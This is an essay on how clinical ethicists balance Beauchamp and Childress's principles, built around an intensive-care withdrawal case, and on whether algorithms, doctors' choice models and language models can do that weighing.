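In *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, Tomlinson argues that balancing begins where reasoning stops. For example, saving a patient's life is a good reason to break a promise to a child, but Beauchamp and Childress give no reason why a life outweighs a promise. They expect us to agree. This is harmless when everyone agrees, but it doesn't help resolve a dispute.

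Tomlinson considers an earlier list of five conditions, which didn't include impartiality. In his view, the first condition begs the question because people disagree about which reasons are better, and the other four only help to avoid or reduce a conflict. Once those four are satisfied, the conflict is real, and someone must still decide which principle matters more.

One of Tomlinson's examples is Larry McAfee, who was quadriplegic after a car accident and wanted to be disconnected from his ventilator. Beauchamp and Childress agreed with a Georgia court that his right to refuse treatment outweighed the state's interest in preserving life. Elsewhere in their book, they write that paternalism becomes easier to justify as the risk to the patient grows or the harm becomes less reversible. They don't explain why that reasoning doesn't apply to McAfee, whose decision would have led to his death.

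Tomlinson mentions in a note that McAfee later changed his mind, after disability groups offered him alternatives to living in hospitals and institutions. This suggests that the conditions can be more useful than Tomlinson allows. Anyone who had applied the third condition by asking whether McAfee had to choose between an institution and death might have found the alternatives sooner. He would still have had the right to refuse the ventilator, but he would have had better options.

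McDougall, Shadbolt and Gillam (2019) accept that much balancing is intuitive and ask how to make it less so in *The practice of balancing in clinical ethics case consultation*. They describe two girls with cancer, based on many real cases, whose parents were considering an unproven operation to preserve fertility. Ellie could have it under an anaesthetic she needed anyway. Aiaysha would need an extra operation, bled more easily, found surgery frightening, and might already have damaged ovaries. The ethics team supported offering the operation to Ellie but not to Aiaysha. Comparing the two cases shows which facts led to the different recommendations, even though there is no common unit for measuring fear against fertility.

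McDougall and colleagues suggest that each member of an ethics committee first score every consideration from 1 to 10. The scores don't measure anything objective, but they show where people disagree. The members then compare considerations in pairs and try to complete the sentence "this matters more than that because...". The family can challenge the stated reasons, which they couldn't do if the committee only said that something was right "on balance".

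*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) makes the deeper objection that specification and balancing both depend on what is good or bad for people, and principlism has no theory of that. For an adult like Mrs B, the doctors can often rely on her own view of a good life. The objection is stronger when nobody knows the patient's view, or when the patient is a baby like Paula, because the decision then has to rest on somebody else's idea of a good life.

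### Auditing Mrs B's two predictions

Before weighing anything, Mrs B's doctors should find out what the two numbers mean.

They ask the developers of the outcome model about past patients who were still in a coma on day five and had estimates like hers. There were 100. Doctors withdrew treatment from 60 of them in the next two days, and all 60 died. Of the 40 whose treatment continued, four recovered their independence, six survived with severe dependence, and 30 died.

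The model's 4% is therefore four out of 100. That figure is right if none of the other 60 patients could have recovered, but if they had the same chance as the 40, the right figure is 10%. The truth probably lies between the two, because doctors usually stop treatment first in the worst cases. Even the 10% is uncertain, since four recoveries among 40 patients are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. Mrs B also has only one bad sign, and the Korean and Italian evidence suggests that many such patients recover well if treatment continues. Her doctors can tell her husband that her chance is low, perhaps between one in 25 and one in ten, and could be higher.

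The developers' figures also show that, among patients whose treatment continued, more survived with severe dependence than recovered their independence. The 4% figure did not include this. If Mrs B would refuse a life of severe dependence, continuing treatment has a serious risk as well as a possible benefit.

The preference predictor's 80% is also less informative than it looks. Its developers say the average for women of her age is 77%, so the other information about Mrs B raised the estimate by only three percentage points. The estimate is also about living permanently with severe dependence, not about spending another week on a ventilator.

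The doctors then ask her husband what she would say if she could hear all this. He answers that she never gave up on anything, but he can't remember her ever talking about disability. His answer is weak evidence that she would want more time, and almost no evidence about whether she would accept dependence.

### Specifying the principles for her

| Principle | What it requires for Mrs B |
|---|---|
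| Respect for autonomy | Follow any refusal she made that covers this situation. If there is none, rely first on what she said and did, and use the predictor only for the question it was built to answer. |
| Non-maleficence | Do not withdraw treatment because of a prognosis that is still unsettled. Do not prolong intensive care once she has no real chance of a life she would accept. |
| Beneficence | Continue while she has a chance of a recovery she would value and the burden of waiting is modest. |
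| Justice | Give her as much time as other patients with the same signs. Count the shortage of beds only if another patient needs hers. |

The first row ranks Mrs B's own words above a prediction, which is the kind of hidden priority that critics of specification complain about. Her words rank higher because they would express her own view, whereas the prediction comes mostly from other women's answers. The doctors have stated this reason, so her husband or a colleague can dispute it.

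The two rules in the second row may conflict, because the longer the doctors wait for a settled prognosis, the more likely they are to prolong treatment that can't help her. "Modest" in the third row is also vague. A week without obvious distress seems modest for a chance of going home, but two months might not.

### What would each option infringe?

| Option | What it infringes |
|---|---|
| Continue with no limit | Autonomy, because she may survive in a state she would probably refuse. Non-maleficence, if weeks of treatment bring no recovery. |
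| Treat for seven more days, then decide again | Autonomy, if she would have refused even a week. Non-maleficence, through the burden of the week and a smaller risk of survival with severe dependence. |
| Withdraw treatment today | Non-maleficence and beneficence, because she might have recovered. Autonomy, if she would have wanted the week. Justice, if other patients with one sign get longer. |

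During the seven-day trial, Mrs B may begin to breathe on her own, and there would then be no ventilator to withdraw. Her doctors might still be able to stop other life-sustaining treatment, such as tube feeding, but the law and her husband's views could make that harder. The doctors should discuss this with him before the trial starts.

### Applying the six conditions

If the doctors choose the trial, they accept the burden of another week of treatment, and some risk that she survives in a condition she would refuse, to avoid ending her life by mistake.

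Their main reason is that a mistaken withdrawal is final, while they can usually correct a mistaken decision to wait by stopping treatment a week later. This gives them a reason to weigh one consideration more heavily than another, which Tomlinson says balancing lacks. Waiting could also have an irreversible result if she survives in a state she would hate. That possibility weakens their reason but doesn't remove it, because it is much less likely within a week than over months of treatment.

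The trial is meant to provide more information, and it has a realistic chance of doing so because some patients wake late and, in the German study, tests misled doctors less often in the second week.

The third condition is that no better option is available. Mrs B has not yet had a second brain scan or a repeat EEG. If these can be done tomorrow, there is no good reason to wait until the end of the week, and if they show a second sign, the doctors should meet her husband again straight away. Looking for an alternative has already shortened the trial for some patients.

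To keep the infringement as small as possible, the doctors agree not to perform a tracheostomy during the trial. They also decide with her husband what to do if her heart stops again. To reduce bad effects, they treat any sign of distress, using short-acting drugs where they can so that sedation doesn't distort the test results. One doctor speaks to her husband every day, so that he doesn't hear about the decision for the first time on day twelve.

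Impartiality is the hardest condition to check. The doctors should ask whether they would offer the same week to a patient whose husband wanted to stop treatment, or to one with no husband. If they wouldn't, they may be giving in to whoever is most insistent. Annoni worries about a doctor judging her own case, so they ask a colleague from another unit to review the plan before seeing either prediction.

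Withdrawing treatment today fails the third and fourth conditions. The strongest reason to withdraw it now is that Mrs B would probably refuse to live with severe dependence, but the trial protects that probable wish almost as well, because doctors can still withdraw treatment next week. Continuing treatment without a limit fails the fourth condition, because it exposes her to more risk than is necessary to find out whether she is recovering.

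The conditions settle so much here because a compromise is available, but by day twelve there may not be one. If Mrs B is following simple instructions, the doctors should continue. If she has two or more signs, they should recommend withdrawal, given the Korean and Italian results for such patients. But she may be unchanged, with one sign and no response. Waiting will then have brought no improvement, and survival with severe dependence will be a larger share of the possible outcomes of continuing, which strengthens the case for stopping. Her husband could still reasonably ask for a second, shorter trial, since slow recoveries do happen. At that point Tomlinson is right, because people who accept all the conditions can still disagree.

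### Recording the reasons

A useful record states what the doctors gave weight to, and why. Mrs B's might read:

"We will continue treatment until day twelve, or until a second sign of severe brain injury appears. Avoiding a mistaken withdrawal matters more to us than sparing her this week of treatment, because death is final and she shows no sign of distress. We gave the 4% estimate little weight because its developers counted patients whose doctors had stopped treatment. We used the 80% prediction only as weak evidence about long-term dependence. Her husband agrees to the trial but not to stopping treatment when it ends. The demand for beds did not affect our decision."

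The last two sentences are important. If Mrs B's husband disputes the decision on day twelve, nobody can claim he had already consented to withdrawal. If the unit fills up on day eight, the doctors will have to record a new reason for stopping rather than pretend it was the original one.

### What if someone ranks the principles differently?

| What comes first | Choice on day five |
|---|---|
| Decisions she has actually made | The trial, because she has made none that applies |
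| Her predicted wishes | Withdrawal, if she would rather die than risk severe dependence |
| Avoiding a mistaken death | The trial, and perhaps another after it |
| Avoiding suffering | Withdrawal, if she is probably in distress |
| Preserving life whatever its quality | Treatment with no limit |
| Saving the most lives | The trial, while a bed is free |

The first two rows both put autonomy first, and the third and fourth both put non-maleficence first. Someone who always puts the same principle first therefore still has to specify it before they know what to do. Veatch ranks autonomy and justice above good and bad results, but a follower of his would still have to decide whether a prediction counts as Mrs B's will.

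The trial is defensible partly because people who rank the principles differently can agree on it. A doctor who mainly fears killing someone who would have recovered and one who cares only about what patients have decided can both accept the next seven days. They may disagree on day twelve, but by then they will know more about her brain, and her husband may have remembered something she said. But someone who believes that life must always continue will object to setting a date, and someone confident that Mrs B would refuse any risk of dependence will think that treating her for another week wrongs her.

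### Changing one fact at a time

**She left a clear written refusal.** This may change the answer, depending on what she wrote. Suppose she refused a ventilator if she was unconscious and doctors thought she was unlikely to regain her independence. That describes her on day five, even if her chance is 10%. The doctors should check that the document is valid and that she understood it, and then withdraw treatment. Neither her husband's hopes nor the doctors' wish for more certainty can override her refusal, because she decided for herself how much uncertainty to accept.

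Suppose she wrote instead that she didn't want to live permanently dependent on others. This is much better evidence than the predictor's 80%, but it doesn't rule out a week of treatment to find out whether she will be dependent, so the trial is still the best choice. On day twelve, though, the doctors would now have a strong reason to stop unless she was clearly recovering.

**Researchers validated the model in a setting where doctors rarely withdraw treatment.** Suppose 500 patients there had estimates like hers, doctors continued treating all of them, and 20 recovered their independence. The recovery rate is again 4%, but it now estimates the chance of recovery if treatment continues, and the true figure probably lies between about 2.5% and 6%. The doctors can no longer argue that early withdrawals have made the estimate too low.

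A 4% chance of recovery still supports a trial of treatment, though less strongly. By the earlier threshold formula, that chance is worth the burden only to someone who values recovery at more than 24 times the burden, compared with nine times for a 10% chance. Mrs B's husband remembers her accepting long odds before, and another week may still show whether she is one of the four in 100 who would recover. A shorter trial might be enough. If he remembered her turning down long odds, withdrawing treatment today would be reasonable. If the validated chance were close to zero, the doctors would learn little from a trial and should recommend stopping treatment.

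Suppose no bed is free, and a man arrives who has a 60% chance of survival with intensive care and almost none without it. The third condition is again the first to check. The hospital may be able to transfer him, postpone planned surgery, or move a patient who no longer needs intensive care. If none of this is possible, the answer may change. Correcting Mrs B's estimate from 4% to 10% doesn't affect the comparison with him. Her estimate and his measure different outcomes, but few patients like her survive at all, so his chance of survival is still higher.

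But the doctors must compare him with everyone in the unit, not only Mrs B. Suppose the patient in the next bed has a reliable 7% chance of recovering independence. If Mrs B's true chance was 10%, the biased estimate of 4% would wrongly put her last. The doctors also need a public rule that allows them to stop one patient's treatment for another's sake, and in a place like Ontario they couldn't stop Mrs B's without her husband's consent or a tribunal's ruling.

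If the doctors do stop her treatment, they should write down that another patient needed the bed, and tell her husband. On Ross's view, her claim to the rest of the week still counts even when it is outweighed. The doctors owe her husband an apology for ending the agreed treatment early, and they owe her good care while she is dying.

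## Can the weighing be put into numbers or given to a machine?

Mrs B's doctors recorded that avoiding a mistaken withdrawal mattered more to them than sparing her a week of treatment. They didn't record how much more, and another team with the same facts might have decided the other way. If both teams put their weights into numbers, anyone could see where they differed. Researchers have tried to get such numbers from ethicists' answers and doctors' choices, and more recently have asked language models to make the decision itself.

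### An algorithm trained on ethicists' answers

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, an early attempt to build Beauchamp and Childress's principles into an algorithm. The only earlier program for clinical ethics they knew of was a 2006 prototype that addressed only whether staff should accept or challenge a competent patient's refusal of beneficial treatment. METHAD covers many kinds of case, including withdrawal of treatment.

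A user enters how likely the treatment is to lengthen or improve the patient's life, by how much, what the risks are, and whether the patient can decide. If the patient can't, the user also enters how well an advance directive fits the situation or how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. The answers go into a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case and others for principles. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of the connections, adds them up, and uses an S-shaped function to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. The nodes keep passing values on until the numbers settle. A final value near 1 means "treat", and one near 0 means "don't treat".

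The researchers derived the weights from 69 cases in published casebooks. Where a casebook gave no preferred solution, ethicists on the team decided what an ethics committee would most likely recommend. The computer started with random sets of weights, kept the sets that best reproduced these solutions, combined them, made occasional random changes and repeated the process.

METHAD's answers matched the ethicists' on 92% of the cases used to train it and 75% of the cases not used in training. The second figure better indicates how it would do with a new patient. That figure is modest, since a program that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time. For withholding or withdrawing treatment, agreement on new cases was 83%. For futile treatment, where a hospital might most want help, it was 60%, though there were only nine such cases in all.

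Meier and colleagues left justice out of METHAD because they would first have had to choose a theory of justice. Libertarians emphasise free choice, egalitarians equal access, utilitarians the greatest total benefit and communitarians the welfare of the group. Health systems in different countries favour different theories. METHAD therefore assesses one patient at a time and leaves cost and scarcity to the user. But people also disagree about what makes a life good and how much a confused patient's wishes should count, and Meier and colleagues had to take a position on both.

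### Why did it favour treating patients who had refused?

At first METHAD made a serious mistake about autonomy. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, it scored treating them anyway 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. In many of the training cases, the right answer was to treat because treatment offered a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects, and the algorithm applied this pattern too broadly.

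A simplified, invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the benefit of treatment adds 3 to the total and the patient's refusal subtracts 2. The total is 1, which the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns into 0.73, so the algorithm recommends treatment. If the refusal subtracts 5 instead, the total is −2, the function gives 0.12, and the algorithm recommends against treatment.

Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding training cases in which autonomy was decisive, which is like moving the 2 towards 5. But in law a competent refusal settles the matter, however large the benefit, rather than being weighed against it. Meier and colleagues could have written this as a rule that applies before any weighing. They avoided methods that rely on such rules because ethical cases are rarely clear-cut, but a competent refusal is a clear-cut case.

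### Weights inferred from doctors' choices

The Dutch system described in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* doesn't contain the four principles. Its developers used a discrete choice experiment to find out what intensive care doctors actually give weight to. This method, which comes from economics, infers what people value from what they choose. It suits decisions that doctors make partly by intuition, because they don't have to explain their reasons.

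The developers chose twelve criteria after meeting with doctors. Then 36 doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals each reviewed 25 hypothetical patients and decided whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. A statistical model estimated how strongly each criterion influenced their choices.

For a new patient, the model calculates one score for continuing (C) and another for a trial (T), with the score for withdrawal fixed at zero. Each criterion has levels numbered from 0, and the model multiplies the level by the criterion's weight. The predicted share of doctors who would withdraw treatment is

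1 ÷ (1 + eᶜ + eᵀ).

The example patient is a 70-year-old who is not improving. The table uses the published weights and omits the criteria at level 0, which add nothing. For this patient, the omitted criteria are a few more weeks in intensive care, limited suffering, working kidneys, no need for tube feeding, and future physical disability that the patient might accept.

| Criterion | Level | Added to C | Added to T |
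|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| No improvement | 1 | 1.250 | 0.282 |
| Age 70 | 2 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty score of 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy of 1–5 years before admission | 1 | 0.487 | 0.341 |
| Mild heart failure expected (NYHA class II) | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung impairment expected | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Moderate neurological impairment expected | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
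| Total | | 1.358 | 1.038 |

Since e¹·³⁵⁸ is about 3.89 and e¹·⁰³⁸ about 2.82, predicted withdrawal is 1 ÷ 7.71, or 13%. The clinical situation is coded 0 for "deterioration" and 1 for "no improvement". Entering "no improvement" as 0 by mistake would give 24%, which is the prediction for a patient who is getting worse.

Changing one fact at a time shows what moves the doctors.

| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
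|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Future disability most likely unacceptable to the patient | 9% | 26% | 64% |
| Aged 85 | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| Getting worse | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| Months more in intensive care, not weeks | 50% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are not the patient's chances of anything. They estimate how such a panel of doctors would divide.

### What do the weights reveal?

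In the weights for choosing between continuing and withdrawing treatment, a patient's view that disability would be unacceptable counts for 3.28 points, and each 15 years of age counts for 1.85. The patient's view therefore has about as much influence as a 27-year difference in age.

Age had this influence even though the form lists frailty, life expectancy and expected disability separately. The developers had expected frailty to matter more. Doctors had also told them that the expected length of stay would affect the decision, but it hardly did. These findings are useful because people are often wrong about what influences them. Whether age should count separately is a moral question that the model can't settle.

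The age weight may also stand in for the patient's chance of survival, which is not one of the twelve criteria. The form has no place to enter Mr A's 10%. If doctors assumed that older patients were less likely to survive, that assumption would appear in the model as a weight on age.

The form has no place for Mr A's remarks about nursing homes either, except as a choice between "possibly acceptable" and "most likely unacceptable" physical disability. Suppose he is getting worse, has the highest frailty score and severe lung damage, had a life expectancy of one to five years before he fell ill, and is at level 0 on everything else except age. Predicted withdrawal is 32% if the doctor enters "possibly acceptable" and 79% if she enters "most likely unacceptable". The doctor and his daughter would still have to work out what he meant, and the form would then record their conclusion as if it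 were a fact about him.

The answer also depends on who was on the panel. The developers published separate weights for the 26 specialists and the 10 fellows, who were still training in intensive care. For the 70-year-old in the first table, the specialists' weights predict that 21% would withdraw treatment, and the fellows' weights predict 2%. Ten fellows are too few to make the 2% reliable, but the two groups' weights differed overall by more than chance would explain.

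Adding up points causes the same problem here as in METHAD. One example is a man of 40 who was healthy before his illness and is not improving. Doctors expect him to need help with walking and looking after himself for the rest of his life, and he would most likely find such disability unacceptable. The model predicts that fewer than 1% of doctors would withdraw treatment and that 93% would continue without setting a trial. His age and earlier good health earn so many points that his own view barely affects the prediction. Doctors might really choose this, or the model might be unreliable for unusual patients. In either case, a hospital would be wrong to treat the 93% as an answer to what he is owed.

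A majority's habits can be evidence of what is right if the majority has relevant knowledge and no shared bias. Intensive care doctors know a lot about what patients go through. But many of them learned their pessimism in hospitals where early withdrawal of treatment kept them from discovering that a prognosis was wrong, and surveys suggest that doctors underestimate disabled people's quality of life. A model of their choices would reproduce both errors. The developers reply, in effect, that many medical societies and laws already let the professional standard determine which treatment is futile. That gives the majority some legal authority, but patients and the public can reasonably ask whether the standard is a good one.

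### Would the public weigh things differently?

The Dutch developers want to test their model on the public because they read earlier experiments as showing that the public chooses withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses do. One of those experiments had a more complicated result. In *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care*, Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) asked 980 staff at 13 Australian units whether they would want treatment to continue if they were the patient. They compared the answers with those of 984 members of the public who had taken almost the same survey.

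The public chose to stop treatment more often than the staff did when the prognosis was good, and less often when it was poor. So the decisions of a system built on the public's choices would depend less on prognosis than those of one built on the staff's, rather than simply withdrawing treatment from more people.

Both groups cared most about independence. The staff's published odds imply that about 11% of them would stop treatment for a patient with the best prognosis in the survey. Raising only the risk of death from 20% to 80% increases that share to 19%, while raising only the risk of needing residential care by the same amount increases it to 42%. Mr A's fear of nursing homes was therefore not eccentric, and many of his doctors would probably share it.

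Anstey and colleagues also asked staff what their own unit would do for such a patient. In 27% of nurses' answers and 23% of doctors' answers, the respondent expected the unit to continue treatment that they would not want for themselves. The reverse was rarer, at 4% and 7%. Anyone who infers weights from choices therefore has to decide whether to ask doctors what they would do for a patient or what they would want for themselves, though neither question is about what this patient wants.

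### Can a language model do the weighing?

A language model needs no form with twelve criteria. A doctor could describe Mrs B in her own words and ask what to do.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 25 American doctors and 12 language models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable choices that served different principles. A language model drafted the dilemmas, and doctors rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed.

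The twelve models answered each case ten times, and eleven of them gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. The doctors were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them made the same choice, but the models' answers varied no more in those cases than in the others. The models' written answers usually mentioned values on both sides. A doctor who asked about Mrs B might therefore read a balanced discussion followed by a firm recommendation, without learning that her colleagues would be evenly divided.

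This consistency largely held when the researchers rephrased the cases for three of the models. The recommendation changed less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they asked again with the same wording. It changed 23% of the time when they reversed the facts that bore on the patient's values.

To infer each model's priorities, Chandak and colleagues labelled every choice as promoting a principle (+1), violating it (−1) or neutral (0). They then found the weights that best explained the choices, much as the Dutch developers had done. Autonomy had 43.7% of the total weight for the doctors as a group, and between 6% and 13% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of individual doctors, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were closest to the group as a whole.

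The weights depend heavily on how the choices are labelled, though. Suppose stopping treatment promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while continuing does the opposite. The choices then differ by 2 points on each principle. With a weight of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for beneficence, the score for stopping is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1, which predicts that someone would stop 73% of the time. If another doctor labels continuing as neutral towards autonomy, the choices differ by only 1 point on that principle, and the weight for autonomy has to double to 1.6 to produce the same 73%.

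When eight doctors relabelled the real cases, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels. With the new labels, the ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the twelve models, and the top principle stayed the same for only six. The models that had differed most from the doctors mostly still did, so the findings about which models differ most from doctors are more reliable than any claim about where a given model ranks a principle such as beneficence.

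The most recent test, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), compared the answers of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B on 60 yes-or-no cases. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time, compared with about 53% expected by chance. The answers were split in 27 of the 59 cases that all five models answered. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, often differed from the rest. It approved the proposed action 17% of the time, while the others did so 39% to 44% of the time.

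The typical case in that study was 18 words long. An 18-word version of Mrs B's story would have to leave out the single test result, the biased training data and her husband's account of her, the facts that determined what her doctors should do.

### What can agreement with experts establish?

Some tests do have an answer key. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,648 questions based on the four principles. About 60% are multiple-choice. The rest are open questions about real dilemmas, and a model earns points for raising the considerations that experts raised in published commentaries. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with 74% on the multiple-choice questions and 81% on the open ones. GPT-4.1 scored 75% and 71%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 70% and 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4 70% and 67%. All four are older models.

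The scores Hong and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that models know ethical principles better than they apply them. The share of multiple-choice questions a model gets right and the share of an expert's points it mentions are different measures, and o3 scored higher on the second. They also conclude that models struggle most with beneficence, but the low scores are in the multiple-choice part, and on the open questions o3 scored 82% for beneficence and 81% for autonomy.

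A high score on such a test shows that a model can raise the points a thoughtful expert would raise. That could help a tired doctor who has forgotten to ask about an advance directive. But the score doesn't show that the model gives those points the right weight. The experts who graded the open answers agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Average agreement with experts can also hide poor performance on hard cases. Suppose a model gets all 60 easy cases in a test of 100 right and guesses at random between two options on the other 40. It will agree with the experts about 80 times overall, but only about half the time on the hard cases, which are the ones where a hospital needs help.

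Two advisers may also agree for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven cases in which all five models had answered "no" and found that the models' main justifications differed materially in two of them. The reasons matter when the facts change. If one adviser opposes withdrawal because Mrs B might recover and another because her husband objects, they will disagree if he changes his mind.

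Designers of a test may also build a ranking of the principles into it. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that autonomy often takes precedence when principles conflict. Beauchamp and Childress reject ranking the principles in advance, so the same answer could match the judgment of one group of experts but not another.

Comparing a system's answers with those of experts is most informative when the system disagrees with them on a case they consider settled. For example, METHAD's scores for patients who had refused treatment revealed a fault that its designers could then work on. When experts are divided, there is no single expert answer to compare with, and Mitsuyama and colleagues rightly say that their results do not establish ethical correctness.

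### Could one machine check another?

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, expect AI agents to take part in medical decisions with little human supervision. They propose that each agent consult an "ethical reasoning module", a second system that reviews the agent's decisions and records the trade-offs. A person could reject any decision, and some decisions, such as irreversible ones, would automatically go to a person.

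Their example is a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. If the agent recommends palliative care, it sets aside his clear wish. If it gives him the treatment, he suffers severe side effects and dies sooner. A second system could flag that the agent had given his wish little weight, but it would need a way to judge how much weight the wish deserves, which is the original problem. If developers built both systems from the same language model, both might also overlook the same things.

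The record would still be valuable because an ethics committee could look for patterns across hundreds of decisions, such as the agent overriding old patients more often than young ones. Withdrawal of treatment is irreversible, so under this proposal a person would always have to review it. The review protects patients only if the reviewer has the time and confidence to disagree.

### The case for numbers

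The best argument for numbers is that doctors already weigh these considerations, and nobody can see how. Mr A's treatment may continue or stop depending on who is on duty. If his unit published a set of weights, staff could notice that two doctors would treat the same patient differently and ask them why. Justice requires that like cases be treated alike, which is hard to check when each doctor decides "on balance".

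Numbers also give critics something specific to challenge. A patients' group can object to a weight of 1.85 for every 15 years of age and ask the hospital to defend or remove it, but it can't do much with a doctor's statement that she considers "the whole picture". Critics can't challenge individual weights this way in neural networks with millions of connections, which is one reason Meier and colleagues chose a network small enough for people to inspect.

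A model can show or hide disagreement among doctors. A family shown the Dutch system's 50%, 37% and 13% would learn that good doctors differ about such a patient, which is more honest than hearing "the team feels". A language model that gives the same recommendation ten times out of ten leaves this disagreement out. Its consistency is valuable if it treats similar patients alike, but it may also apply one contestable view of autonomy to thousands of patients. Chandak and colleagues found that the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did, but that variety doesn't help a patient whose hospital uses only one of them.

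### The case against

The numbers are less exact than they look. The Dutch model predicts that 64% of doctors would withdraw treatment from the 70-year-old who would find disability unacceptable. Moving only the weights for the patient's values to the ends of their 95% confidence intervals changes this to 46% or 79%. The model also assumes that an increase in age from 40 to 55 matters as much as one from 70 to 85, though the developers' checks suggested otherwise. Across the 900 choices in the experiment, it typically gave a probability of about 45% to the option the doctor had picked, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. This is a weak basis for deciding about one person, though it is a respectable result for research on how doctors think.

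Any list of criteria leaves things out. The Dutch developers say theirs omits religious beliefs, earlier meetings with the family, pressure on beds and the diagnosis, and they note that real decisions develop over days while their cases capture a single moment. Meier and colleagues explain that an omission can distort a system's recommendations. If METHAD had no question about harm to the patient's quality of life, it would learn to recommend any treatment that prolonged life enough, even if the patient spent the extra year in excruciating pain.

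A fixed list of options is just as limiting. Chandak and colleagues wrote cases without an obvious third choice so that they could compare answers. But at the bedside, looking for a third choice is often the most useful thing anyone does, and it is one of the six conditions for balancing. A program that only scored Larry McAfee's two apparent options, an institution or death, could not have found another.

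Finally, a doctor who sees that only 13% of her colleagues would withdraw treatment may doubt her own judgment even when it is sound, particularly if she is junior or afraid of a complaint. The Dutch developers acknowledge that their system could reinforce majority opinion, and they cite a study suggesting that colleagues have at least a modest influence on how intensively doctors treat dying cancer patients. They hope that showing percentages instead of a recommendation will reduce the pressure to conform, though doctors may find their peers' views harder to ignore than a computer's advice.

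The effect could also build on itself. Suppose 64% of doctors would withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, and half the others change their minds after seeing that figure. In the next survey, 82% will be in favour, although nobody has found a new reason to withdraw it. As with a prognosis, doctors could write down their own view before they open the program, and the unit could then ask those in the minority to speak first.
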